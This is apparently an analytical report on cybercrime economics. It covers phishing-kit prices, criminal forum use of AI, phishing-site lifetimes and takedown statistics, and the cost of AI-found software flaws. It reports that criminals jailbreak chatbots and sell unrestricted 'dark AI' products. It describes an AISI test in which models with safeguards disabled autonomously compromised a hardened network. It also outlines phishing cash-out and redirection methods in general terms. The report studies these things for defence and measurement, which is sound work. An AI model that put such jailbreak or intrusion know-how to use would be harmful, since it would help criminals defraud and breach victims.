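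Prices may have risen because phishing had become harder. SoS-VO's *Phishing Kit Prices Skyrocketed in 2019 by 149%* attributes the rise partly to hacking becoming more difficult. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Black Market Phishing Kits Soars 149% in 2019* suggests that criminals wanted more complex kits, possibly because security tools had got better at stopping ordinary attacks.

The average price can't show whether a given type of kit has become cheaper, because it also depends on the mix of kits on sale. Suppose 90% of kits in 2018 were simple ones at $50 and 10% were advanced ones at $770, for an average of $122. If both types were 10% cheaper by 2019, at $45 and $693, but advanced kits had grown to 40% of the market, the average would rise to $304.

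These shares are invented, but Group-IB's reported price ranges suggest that something similar may have happened. Prices ran from $10 to $824 in 2018 and from $20 to $880 in 2019. If every kit had become 149% more expensive, the most expensive one would have cost about $2,050 in 2019. Group-IB also said that prices depend on the quality and number of the fake pages and on whether the seller provides technical support.

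Prices could also have risen because more people wanted to buy kits, which would attract new sellers. In that case, part of the increase went to sellers as profit, and phishing need not have become any harder. Either way, the increase was small for buyers. An extra $182 spread over 100 paying victims is less than $2 per victim.

It is also unclear how many phishers paid these prices. Group-IB found kits on only 4% of the 2.7 million phishing pages it detected in 2019. Group-IB attributed this to criminals deleting or hiding the files so that investigators can't find them, although The Daily Swig took it to mean that most phishing sites don't use kits.

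This happened about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the average price of a kit can more than double in a year without generative AI. A similar jump today wouldn't be evidence of an AI effect.

### Prices and offers in 2026

Recent surveys of the underground market contain few prices. In *The Phishing Kits Economy in Cybercrime Markets*, Morag analysed 8,627 posts from the previous year for Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums. Only 33 posts clearly came from sellers and 101 from buyers. Another 22% looked like scams or fakes, and 21% were news articles or irrelevant. Some kits were free or cost about $20, while one buyer was looking for a kit priced at $2,000. Thirty-three listings are too few to establish a price trend when prices differ by a factor of 100, especially since many sales take place in replies to posts.

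*Illicit Enterprise* (Taisiia G., 2026), by an analyst at the security company Intel 471, describes 197 phishing-related offers from 170 accounts. It gives no prices, but about 61 of the offers were job advertisements, which show what kind of help criminals were looking for. Of these, 35 were for people who could bring visitors to phishing pages, seven were for programmers and six were for people to phone victims.

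Traffic was therefore in much greater demand than programming, which is the work AI does best. Perhaps few phishers ever needed a programmer because they could buy a kit, or AI may already have replaced some of the programmers they used to hire. Comparable figures from before 2022 would help distinguish these explanations.

How much phishing-kit sellers compete is also unclear. ITPro's *Phishing kits soared in popularity last year* reports a finding by the security company Barracuda that the number of known phishing-as-a-service kits doubled in 2025. But Morag cites an estimate that Tycoon 2FA alone accounted for almost 90% of recent incidents involving such services. A service that dominant could keep much of its savings from AI as profit.

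Published subscription prices for phishing services are scarce. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026) describes a dozen Chinese-language services but does not list their prices. Even if the prices were known, these services would be hard to compare with a phishing kit, because many also offer domain names, servers, bulk messaging and money laundering. One of them, YY Lai Yu, has more than 400 page templates and supports phishing in 119 countries.

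Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that basic subscriptions to chatbots for criminals start at a few dozen dollars, while professional systems can cost thousands. FraudGPT, an assistant for writing scams and fake pages, cost a few hundred dollars a month when it appeared in 2023. Rapid7 warns that these prices are only a rough guide, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them. Many products are ordinary models sold under a new name, so buyers may be paying mostly for the branding.

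Disruptions can make subscription prices misleading too. After a takedown, customers may have to pay more elsewhere, or rival services may cut their prices to attract them. A service can also change under the same name. Morag describes how the infrastructure of a kit called Salty2FA deteriorated in late 2025 and its operations began to switch to Tycoon 2FA's servers. A customer could have paid the same price before and after the switch for quite different products.

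### A price index for phishing kits

Statisticians face a similar problem with computers, which improve every year, so they adjust the prices for quality. The simplest way to do this for phishing kits is to follow the price of one kit from month to month, which works until the developer updates the kit or somebody leaks it.

A more flexible method estimates how much each feature adds to the price:

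ln(price) = base level for the month + b₁ × relay + b₂ × hosting + b₃ × number of brands

"Relay" is 1 if the kit can relay logins to the real site, as Tycoon 2FA does, and 0 if it can't. "Hosting" works the same way. A researcher would fit the equation to many sales from different months. If b₁ were 1.1, a kit with a relay would cost about three times as much as an otherwise identical kit without one. If the base level fell from 4.61 to 4.38, the price of a basic kit would have fallen from about $100 to $80, regardless of how the average price had changed.

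The data would need to be much better than a collection of advertisements. Researchers would have to buy a sample of kits, as Mirian and colleagues paid for break-ins, record what they paid, test whether each kit works, and check it for backdoors. They would need to treat free kits separately, because zero has no logarithm and the kit's author may take stolen data instead of payment.

The index should also give more weight to the kits criminals use most. One way to measure use is the method of Bijmans and colleagues, who identified each kit by its unusual file names and text, then searched live websites for these features. They found 1,363 phishing domains that used the kits in their collection.

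Features can lose their value as defences improve, so a second index is needed. Suppose a $50 kit once got a phisher into most bank accounts, but after banks introduce two-factor authentication, he needs a $150 kit to get into the same share. If neither kit's price has changed, an index based on features shows no change, although the phisher now has to spend three times as much. The second index would track the price of the cheapest kit that still works against a typical account. The difference between the two indices would show the cost that better defences have added for the phisher.

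If AI saves kit developers a lot of work and they compete, the base level should fall. Features made of text and code, such as translated pages, should become cheaper faster than hosting or bulk messaging. The number of brands is a particularly good test. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a service, Darcula, that uses AI and browser automation to copy a genuine website when a customer enters its address. The models in Ji and colleagues' laboratory tests were often unreliable, but if such generators are reliable, few customers will pay extra for a large library of templates, and b₃ should move towards zero.

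A falling price could also mean that fewer people want kits, perhaps because phishers have started to write their own pages with a chatbot. Sales should rise as the price falls if kits have become cheaper to produce, but drop if demand has weakened. Nobody outside the market can count sales, but the number of live domains that use each kit could serve as a proxy.

Even a clear fall in the index might matter little to phishers, because kits and subscriptions are only part of their costs.

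### What criminals write about AI

Hughes and colleagues looked for evidence that AI saves criminals time on their own work, which prices can't show. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Their search terms included "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. They kept threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. This left 97,895 threads, many only loosely related to AI because the search terms also included common words such as "model" and "prompt".

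The researchers couldn't read all of these, so they combined three samples. They chose 300 threads at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 from topics that a statistical model had identified. They also used a small open AI model to find threads about coding or hacking with AI, which added 2,603. Two researchers analysed the resulting 3,203 threads by theme, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

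About 80% of the threads that the AI model selected were relevant, but the model was almost always wrong when it had to classify whether a thread described, for example, someone overcoming a barrier. The threads it selected were also overwhelmingly about coding, although other uses of AI were far more common on the forums. Without the random samples, the study would have greatly exaggerated how much criminals code with AI.

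Forum members were keenly interested in "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertise as free of the usual restrictions. Most asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used these products successfully. People who claimed to have developed one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". In an earlier study cited by Hughes and colleagues, Lin and others found that 212 such services ran on only eight underlying systems.

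Getting ordinary chatbots to ignore their restrictions became harder. From late 2024, forum members complained that new methods usually stopped working within a week. They could use open models instead, but these were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that restrictions work better than critics assume, because they make large-scale misuse more expensive even when a determined person can get round them. They suggest that the price of services that make abusive AI images could be used to measure how well some restrictions work.

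AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already program. They spent less time looking up errors or searching for examples, though checking the AI's work used up some of the time saved. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of a program was broken or explain the problem to the AI. They also had less to gain, because they could download a script that already worked. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or make a meaningfully better malicious program.

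People mainly used AI for bulk fraud and other schemes that earn very little from each attempt. They filled websites with generated text to earn advertising money, ran social media bots and sold AI-written e-books. Some used AI in romance fraud and to sell fake sexual conversations. One seller described answering customers in a cloned voice and occasionally using a live deepfake on a video call. Most of this still took a lot of human work, since people had to edit the text and hide their bots from platforms.

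The forums contain little direct evidence about phishing against companies or bank customers, even though Hughes and colleagues consider persuasive emails one of AI's larger contributions to crime. Their study is therefore stronger evidence about technical skill than about the cost of phishing.

They later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. Coding with Claude had become common, mostly for ordinary programming tasks, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Many members reported that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. Others finished a program with AI but couldn't find a way to make money from it.

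The fall in prices for software work is what one would expect if every programmer can work faster and competition passes much of the saving on to customers, including criminals who need a program written. But forum members also talked more about phone farms and about renting household internet connections to disguise their bots. AI can't supply either, so cheaper code may not lower the total cost by much.

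### Why cheap tools don't always lead to more crime

Hughes and colleagues explain their findings using a six-stage account by Anderson and others of how criminals adopt a technology. Growth can stop at any stage.

| Stage | Meaning | What the forums show about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The technology exists and criminals can get it | Most use ordinary products such as ChatGPT and Claude |
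| Barriers to entry | Newcomers need skills or resources | Beginners still struggle to check and repair code |
| Pathways to scale | Criminals find ways to grow beyond experiments | AI helps them run more spam sites, bots and fake profiles |
| Bottlenecks | Something in short supply slows growth | People still have to edit text and manage accounts |
| Weak defenders | Nobody effectively stops the activity | Platforms ban bots, but AI can make bots look more human |
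| Saturation | Competition or a lack of victims ends growth | Spam sites earn less, and potential victims become warier |

Romance fraud illustrates saturation. Forum members complained that some potential victims now talked to chatbots instead, and that others expected anyone they met online to be a bot. AI had made each conversation cheaper, but fewer conversations led to money. Some fraudsters responded by charging more for more personal contact, which took more of their time.

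Cashing out stolen card details can be the bottleneck for phishers, and it can become easier for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Chinese-language phishing services that Google Threat Intelligence Group studied show the phisher a victim's card details as the victim types them. The phisher uses these details to add the card to a digital wallet on his own phone, which prompts the bank to send the victim a one-time code. Once the victim enters the code on the fake page, the phisher can pay in shops or withdraw cash. If this method makes cashing out cheaper, phishing could grow while AI is spreading even if AI contributed little to the growth.

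### Criminals who don't post on forums

Anyone can join the forums in the study, so professional gangs and state hackers have little reason to discuss their methods there. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had brought large gains, forum members would be selling AI-based tools and guides, as they did with earlier technologies. But they concede that someone with a profitable method may prefer to keep it secret, and that some criminals may have moved to Telegram or Discord.

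Rare successes are also easy to miss in a sample. If none of 300 randomly chosen threads describes a successful new technique, up to about 1% of all 97,895 threads, or almost 1,000, could still describe one. The targeted sample and the 20,000 further discussions make such a large number unlikely, but they can't rule out a few important cases. The data end on 10 July 2026, so they don't cover what criminals have done with models released since.

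Hughes and colleagues found no serious criminal tools for sale that included a language model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that several Chinese-language phishing services, which advertise on Telegram, had adopted AI. Both findings can be correct. A customer who uses Darcula's page generator benefits from AI without having to mention it on a forum, so a search for "GPT" or "Claude" would miss him. AI may therefore reach beginners through the services they rent, even if they can't do much with a chatbot themselves. Google doesn't report how much labour the generator saves or whether customers pay less because of it.

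AI companies can see misuse that never appears on a forum, because they have records of what people ask their models to do. But they usually can't see whether a crime earned any money, or what criminals do with other companies' models. Anthropic's report on the state-sponsored campaign that Maschmeyer examined has the same strength and weakness. Hughes and colleagues cite doubts raised in a rebuttal about whether the reported efficiency gains made much difference, and they warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat.

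Security companies' figures often leave AI's contribution unclear. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that device-code phishing increased by 1,380% in the first four months of 2026 compared with the second half of 2025, according to the security company Huntress. In these attacks, the victim enters a code on a genuine login page and unknowingly gives the attacker's device access to the account. Huntress links much of the increase to subscription services that combine phishing kits with AI. But a service that made the technique easy to use could have caused a similar increase without AI, and the figure doesn't measure what the attacks cost.

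Rapid7 agrees with Hughes and colleagues that criminals mainly use AI to speed up routine work and that many "dark AI" products are ordinary models under another name. But it also argues that AI lets less experienced people do work they couldn't do before. Rapid7 supports this mostly by describing what the products offer, whereas Hughes and colleagues looked for beginners who had succeeded and found hardly any.

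Axios also reports that criminals generally lack the money and computing power for the most advanced AI. Stolen access could weaken that limit. Rapid7 found stolen AI accounts for sale on criminal forums, and a criminal with a hijacked access key can run a model at the key owner's expense. Comparing the price of a stolen account with that of an official subscription would show how much the buyer saves.

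## How long phishing sites stay online

A phisher pays for a site before it earns anything, so the cost per success depends partly on how many victims reach the site before it stops working. Researchers were timing phishing sites long before generative AI appeared. Published lifetimes range from two hours to four months, mostly because researchers timed different things.

### Four ways to time a site

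Time online runs from a site's launch until it stops working. The hosting company, the registrar or the criminal can take it offline. Time to detection runs from launch until somebody, such as a customer or a bank's security contractor, first reports the site. Time to blocklisting ends when a blocklist operator adds the address, so that browsers can warn visitors. Takedown time runs from detection until the host or registrar removes the site.

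Outsiders rarely see a phishing site launch, so most studies measure takedown time from detection, which can make slow defenders look fast. Suppose a criminal launches a site at 8:00, a bank notices it at 12:00 and the host removes it at 13:00. The takedown time is one hour, but the site was online for five. If the bank had noticed the site at 9:00 and the host had removed it at 11:00, the takedown time would have been two hours, but the site would have been online for only three.

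A site can also disappear without a takedown. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors that 90,356 phishing domains returned once they stopped working. For 67%, the domain name no longer led to a server, and for 27%, the page was gone. A registrar or host can cause either error, but so can a phisher who shuts down their own site.

### Averages, long tails and sites that outlive the study

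Most phishing sites disappear quickly but a few last for weeks, so the mean lifetime can be much longer than the median. For example, if ten sites last 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 20, 60 and 400 hours, the median is 5.5 hours and the mean is 51, although eight of the ten disappear within a day. The median describes a typical site, while the mean better reflects the total time that sites spend online, most of which comes from the two longest-lived sites in this example.

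In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), Moore and Clayton found that ordinary phishing sites stayed online for a mean of 62 hours and a median of about 20 hours. Sites run by one well-organised gang lasted longer.

Some sites are still online when a study ends, so researchers know only that they lasted at least that long. Leaving these sites out would make lifetimes look too short, so survival analysis includes them for the time they were observed. Suppose researchers follow ten sites, and four go offline on the first day. The researchers found two of the other six exactly one day before the study ended, so they can follow only four sites into a second day.

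| Day | Sites followed | Sites that stop | Share that survive the day | Share still online at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 67% | 30% |

Each figure in the last column is the previous one multiplied by the share of sites that survive that day. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, and a graph of the last column is a survival curve. The curve falls below 50% on the second day, so the median site lasts between one and two days. If the researchers had left out the two sites they couldn't follow, the share surviving three days would have been 25% instead of 30%.

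The method assumes that sites researchers can no longer observe would have lasted about as long as the others. This assumption can fail if criminals or hosts change their behaviour during the study, because the newest sites have the shortest records.

### From the first victim to the end of the domain

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) came closest to timing a whole attack. Many phishing pages load logos and other files from the real company's servers, so the company can see when people visit them. The study used a year of these records from a major financial company, ending in September 2019. On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit and the last. Sites were detected almost nine hours after the first visit, when 63% of the victims had already visited.

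After detection, browser warnings took several more hours to have their full effect. Attacks were still 72% as effective as before after one hour, 44% after two, and 10% or less after seven. The method covers only phishing pages that load something from the real company, which made up about 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at the company studied.

The largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the victims. One campaign lasted 259 days and received about 145,000 visits from people the company recognised as customers. Another received almost 50,000 such visits in a single day, so a site can do a lot of damage even if it is online only briefly.

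Lee and colleagues measured how long phishing sites stay online after detection. Over five months they collected 286,237 phishing addresses from a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, and visited each site every half hour until three visits in a row had failed. The median lifespan was 5.5 hours and the mean was 54 hours. These measurements probably miss much of the damage, because they start when a site enters the feed, and Oest and colleagues found that most victims come before detection. Lee and colleagues nevertheless cite Oest and colleagues to support their argument that the period before a site enters the feed is negligible.

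Lee and colleagues also found that sites that changed their appearance more often lasted longer. The median lifetime was 1.93 hours for sites that changed once and 17 days for those that changed more than 100 times. They conclude that changing appearance helps sites evade detection. That may be true, but their method of measurement partly guarantees the result. A program that visits every half hour needs about 50 hours to see 100 changes, so a site that disappeared on its first day could not have been in the group with more than 100.

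Google's blocklist, which Chrome, Safari and Firefox use, listed only 18% of the addresses. Lee and colleagues report that 84% of sites had gone offline before Google detected them, but they seem to have compared how long the sites stayed online with Google's average detection delay of 4.5 days. The median delay was 5.8 hours, by which time only a little over half of the sites had gone offline.

Domain names usually last longer than the pages on them. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains and found that registrations ended an average of 11.5 days after detection. For names that criminals had registered themselves, the median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days. Criminals can register a name well before they need it, so the phishing may have been going on for less time than that.

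*An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025) gives the longest lifetimes. Agarwal and colleagues studied scam texts that customers of a UK mobile operator had reported, and followed 5,854 domains through records of internet lookups, which show when a name still led to a server. The median lifetime was 118 days; 83% of domains were active after 10 days and 66% after 100. Some of these names are much older than the scams. The records first show uk-delivery.com in 2014, for example, and Agarwal and colleagues think people have probably re-registered it several times since.

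The median may also depend on how long the study lasted. The share of active domains fell by only 17 percentage points between day 10 and day 100, then by another 16 in the next 18 days. The researchers collected reports for 126 days, so part of the late drop may have occurred because data collection was ending.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton | First report of the site | Site disappears | Median 20 hours, mean 62 hours |
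| Oest and colleagues | First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | Mean 21 hours |
| Lee and colleagues | Site enters the APWG feed | Three visits in a row fail | Median 5.5 hours, mean 54 hours |
| Lim and colleagues | Detection | Domain registration ends | Mean 11.5 days |
| Agarwal and colleagues | First sighting of the domain | Last sighting of the domain | Median 118 days |

These results can all be true because the studies measure different intervals. For example, a criminal might register a domain on 1 March and launch a phishing page there on the morning of 17 March. The first victim arrives at 10:00, the APWG feed lists the page at 19:00, the last victim arrives at 23:00 and the host deletes the page at midnight. The registrar cancels the domain on 29 March. Lee and colleagues would record a lifetime of five hours, Oest and colleagues 13 hours, Lim and colleagues 12 days, and Agarwal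 and colleagues up to 28 days.

The studies also sampled different attacks, which seems to affect the lifetimes they found. Agarwal and colleagues looked at texts that had got past the operator's filters. The phone numbers behind "Hi Mum" scams, in which the sender poses as the victim's child, had a median life of 29 days. An earlier study of texts that filters had blocked found a median of 14 days.

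### The NCSC's takedown figures

The UK's NCSC has run a takedown service since 2016, using the security company Netcraft as its contractor. Its annual reports give the median "availability" of phishing sites, in effect the time from when the service finds a site until the site goes offline. The 2016 and 2017 figures below come from two summaries of the first report, ITPro's *NCSC blocks millions of cyber attacks launched against UK* and Graham Cluley's *One year later, the UK’s Active Cyber Defence is seeing good results*. The others come from the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report for 2019 and its successors for 2020 and 2021.

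| Year | Sites posing as UK government, median | Share of these gone within 24 hours | Phishing hosted in the UK, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, before the service | 42 hours | 39% | 26 hours |
| 2017 | 10 hours | 66% | 3 hours |
| 2018 | 12.7 hours | 60% | not given |
| 2019 | 14.7 hours | 60% | 12 hours |
| 2020 | 21.2 hours | 52% | 14.5 hours |
| 2021 | 14.3 hours | 58% | 10 hours |

ITPro describes the first two figures in the second column as averages, so they may not be medians. If they are comparable with the rest, most of the improvement came in the first year, and removal then slowed until 2020.

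One hosting company, Namecheap, accounts for much of what happened next. In 2020 it hosted 29% of the campaigns that posed as the UK government, and its median removal time was 47 hours. By January 2021 its share had reached nearly 70%. The NCSC then showed Namecheap the figures, and the two agreed on a faster way to report sites. Namecheap was also changing its own procedures at the time. Its median fell from 66 hours to less than two by April, and phishers began to move elsewhere. Some other hosts were very slow. MultiDC.net's median was 417 hours in 2021.

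The NCSC also widened the range of sites it counted in 2020, when it began to remove fake shops and investment scams. The median time for all its takedowns rose from 11 hours in 2019 to 44 hours in 2020, but would have been 17 hours without the new categories. Fake shops alone had a median of 341 hours. Most of the apparent drop in performance therefore came from the change in scope.

The published figures are harder to compare after 2021. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year*, which covers 2022, gives no median for sites posing as the government. It says that malicious addresses reported by the public went offline within six hours on average.

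The best-known recent figure comes from the UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, who said in an October 2025 speech that the service had removed 1.2 million phishing campaigns, half of them within an hour of detection (*Minister calls on business leaders to act now against cyber risks*). Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) similarly reports that more than 50% of phishing addresses were gone within an hour. But it gives 1.2 million as the total for takedowns of every kind over the past year, including fake shops and malicious software. Jarvis may have described the total too narrowly, or the two figures may cover different periods.

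The medians for 2021 and 2025 aren't directly comparable. The 2021 median, 14.3 hours, covers campaigns posing as the UK government, while the 2025 median, an hour or less, covers all the phishing that the service removes. In October 2017, NCSC's *National Cyber Security Centre* had already said that the service had cut the average time a phishing site is online from 27 hours to one. Takedowns therefore seem at least 14 times faster in 2025 than in 2021, but no faster than in 2017.

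Because the latest figure is a median, it also doesn't show how long the slower half of campaigns lasted. In 2021, a quarter of the campaigns posing as the government lasted more than 60 hours, and the mean was almost 140 hours. A takedown service could halve its median by speeding up the easy removals while these slow campaigns stayed online just as long.

Netcraft carries out the takedowns, times them and sells similar services to other customers, so it has reason to choose flattering figures, though they aren't necessarily wrong. For example, it says rapid takedowns helped reduce the UK's share of the world's phishing sites from 5% in 2016 to between 1% and 2% now. But in its report for 2020, the NCSC says the number of campaigns hosted in the UK had hardly changed since 2016, and that the share had fallen because phishing grew elsewhere.

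### From time online to exposure

A shorter life protects people only if fewer of them reach malicious sites. Exposure is the number of potential victims who reach these sites before somebody blocks or removes them:

exposure = number of sites × visits per site per hour × hours before blocking or removal

Suppose criminals run 1,000 phishing sites, each of which gets ten visits an hour and stays online for ten hours. Total exposure is 100,000 visits. If defenders halve the time online to five hours and criminals double the number of sites to 2,000, exposure is still 100,000 visits, even though the takedown figures would show a large improvement.

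This assumes that the new sites attract as many visitors per hour as the old ones. If criminals spread the same number of messages over twice as many sites, each site gets five visits an hour and exposure falls to 50,000. More sites therefore do the most harm when criminals can also send more messages, which requires SIM cards or hijacked accounts as well as text.

Visits to a phishing site also aren't spread evenly over its life. If 70% of them come in the first half, halving the site's life prevents only 30% of visits. If attackers then doubled the number of sites, total visits would be 40% higher than before either change.

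Exposure also depends on how many people visit each site. In the data of Oest and colleagues, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. Defenders could have cut the median lifetime to zero by removing the other 90% as soon as they appeared, but that would have protected only 11% of the victims. An exposure estimate should therefore add up visits across all sites, because multiplying the number of sites by a typical site's lifetime could be badly wrong.

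Blocking can end exposure to a phishing site while the site is still online. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts* describes a British scheme called Share and Defend, in which the NCSC passes lists of malicious sites to internet providers. The providers then block their customers' connections to those sites. If the hosting company takes another week to remove a listed page, only people whose providers don't take part are still exposed during that week.

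### What it costs to replace a site

After a takedown, the phisher bears the cost of a new site and loses victims until it is running. The new site can be very cheap. Lim and colleagues found names with endings such as .top and .shop on sale for about $1 each, and some registrars offer bulk discounts. Lim and colleagues classified 66% of the domains in their data as registered by criminals rather than hijacked. Moura found mostly hijacked names, but that data covered a few national domains, some of which restrict who can register.

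Suppose a phisher needs half an hour to set up a replacement site, and his time is worth $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage in Heiding and colleagues' model. With a $1 domain and excluding hosting, the site costs him $3.74. If it gets 200 visitors and he earns money from 7.42% of them, the share that Oest and colleagues report as a minimum, he has about 15 victims, and the site costs him about 25 cents per victim.

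If faster takedown halves the number of visitors, the site costs 50 cents per paying victim. If AI then cuts the set-up time from 30 minutes to three, the cost falls to 17 cents, which is less than it was before takedowns got faster. These amounts are all tiny compared with the $13.60 that a money mule would take from a $136 theft, so even if replacing the site were free, the phisher's total cost per success would hardly change.

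When a phishing site goes offline, losing visitors can cost the phisher more than losing the site. If he spent $20 on messages to attract the 200 visitors, the messages cost him $1.35 per paying victim. If the site goes offline after 100 visitors, the links in the other messages no longer work, and the cost doubles to $2.70 per paying victim.

Phishers can avoid this loss with redirection, where the link in the message leads to an intermediate address that forwards the victim to the current site. When a host removes that site, the phisher points the intermediate address at a new one, and the links already sent keep working. Only 4% of the phishing emails that Oest and colleagues matched to a site contained the address of the final page. Lee and colleagues describe a campaign against Instagram users that changed its destination nine times in 24 hours. To disable the links in such messages,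 defenders have to block or remove the intermediate address as well.

Short lifetimes may still discourage some criminals. The NCSC noticed that most of the drop in its takedowns in 2022 came from extortion emails and cryptocurrency investment scams, which were among the shortest-lived. It suggested that attackers might be moving to scams with better returns. This is plausible, but the fall in cryptocurrency prices that year could also have made fake investments harder to sell.

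### What takedown times can say about AI

Generative AI could shorten the time phishing sites stay online by helping either defenders or attackers. Defenders can use it to recognise sites sooner and write reports to hosts. Phishers who can replace a site in three minutes have less reason to keep an old one running, so they may abandon it before it appears on a blocklist. Fake delivery sites already go offline very quickly, and those posing as the US Postal Service last a median of 1.76 hours. Lee and colleagues suggest that this reflects the attackers' fast, aggressive strategy, but efficient defenders would also make the median this short.

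AI could also help defenders without changing the takedown time. If it cut detection time from eight hours to four, and hosts still took two hours to remove a site, each site would be online for six hours instead of ten. If phishers responded by running two-thirds more sites, and visits were spread evenly over the time sites are online, exposure would return to its old level. The published takedown time would reflect neither the defenders' gain nor the attackers' response.

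Better detection can increase the measured median takedown time. If AI finds obscure phishing sites that nobody used to report, and their hosts are slow to remove them, the statistics will include these longer-lived sites for the first time.

The apparent improvement between 2021 and 2025 is weak evidence about AI. Neither Jarvis nor Netcraft credits AI for it, and Namecheap had already become much faster in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A few more agreements like Namecheap's with other large hosts could have produced much of the change.

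To separate the two effects, researchers would need to track phishing sites targeting the same brands over several years and record when each site launched, was detected, began to trigger browser warnings and disappeared. They would also need to count visits and group sites into campaigns. If AI mainly helped defenders, detection should become faster and visits per campaign should fall. If it mainly made sites easier to replace, each campaign should use more sites for shorter periods, with little change in its total visits. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as cheaper domains, and find out what attackers pay for a new site and what defenders pay for a takedown.

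## The cost of finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws

AI may save attackers more when they exploit software flaws than when they phish. Phishers could already copy a kit for almost nothing, while breaking into a well-kept network took experts, who are scarce and expensive. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, calls this shortage "attacker scarcity" in *Offense at Scale*. Like Murphy and Stone, it argues that cheaper attacks will expose small firms that experts used to ignore, but its analysis contains no prices.

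The work divides into four steps, each with its own measure.

| Step | Who does it | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Attackers, developers and independent researchers | Cost per finding: spending on the search divided by the number of real flaws found |
| Exploiting it | Attackers | Time to exploit: from publication of the flaw to the first known attack |
| Patching it | The program's developers | Time to fix: from the first report to the release of a repair |
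| Installing the patch | Everyone who runs the program | Share of systems updated after a given number of days |

An attacker can skip finding a flaw by waiting for someone else to publish one. Defenders still have to install the patch on every system they want it to protect.

### Finding a flaw

Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, reports in *The falling cost of a hack* that it set seven publicly available models to look for one critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The best of the older models ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and by September the search took 13 minutes and cost $4.24.

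Xint knew the flaw was there. If only one search in a hundred turned up such a flaw, each finding would cost $424. A single flaw also can't show how much prices have fallen in general.

Developers can buy the same AI search for flaws as attackers at the same price, so the two sides' savings would cancel out if computing were the only cost. But developers also have to check what the model finds. According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws in important software over six months, and people could review only about 6,000.

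Suppose an expert needs two hours to check each possible flaw and earns $62 an hour, the wage for a developer in Heiding and colleagues' phishing model. When the cost of the search falls from $43 to $4, the developer's total cost falls by 23%, from $167 to $128. An attacker who can find out whether the flaw is real by trying it doesn't need the expert, so he saves 91%. For this step alone, the shift would be about 2.1 in the attacker's favour. Developers can narrow the gap by having AI confirm each flaw on a test copy, and the attacker still has to pay for the rest of the attack.

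### A break-in for $168

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the cost of a nearly complete break-in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI had deliberately built a weak route for the models to find into an easier network it used in April, but Zero Energy had no such route. The models had to take administrative control of the company's research systems without human help.

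*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median times and costs, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of successful runs.

| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
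| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Every completed run of the two Astra models succeeded, so these medians are also the typical cost of a success. The fastest run cost about $50. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the easier network in only three of ten attempts in April.

Several conditions made the break-in easier than a real one. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so a criminal using the public version would probably get refusals. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alerts. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. The network was small, without cloud services or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search.

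However, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz notes that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve it. Criminals may also get similar models without safeguards. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind the best models by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It warned that this didn't predict how soon they would match the more recent jumps in capability.

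AISI didn't time human experts on the same network, so the $168 cost doesn't measure how much AI saves. If an expert needed 80 hours at $62 an hour, the work would cost $4,960, about 30 times as much as using AI. But if the criminal also had to spend $5,000 on extorting the victim and laundering the money, the total would be $9,960 with the expert and $5,168 with AI, less than a twofold difference.

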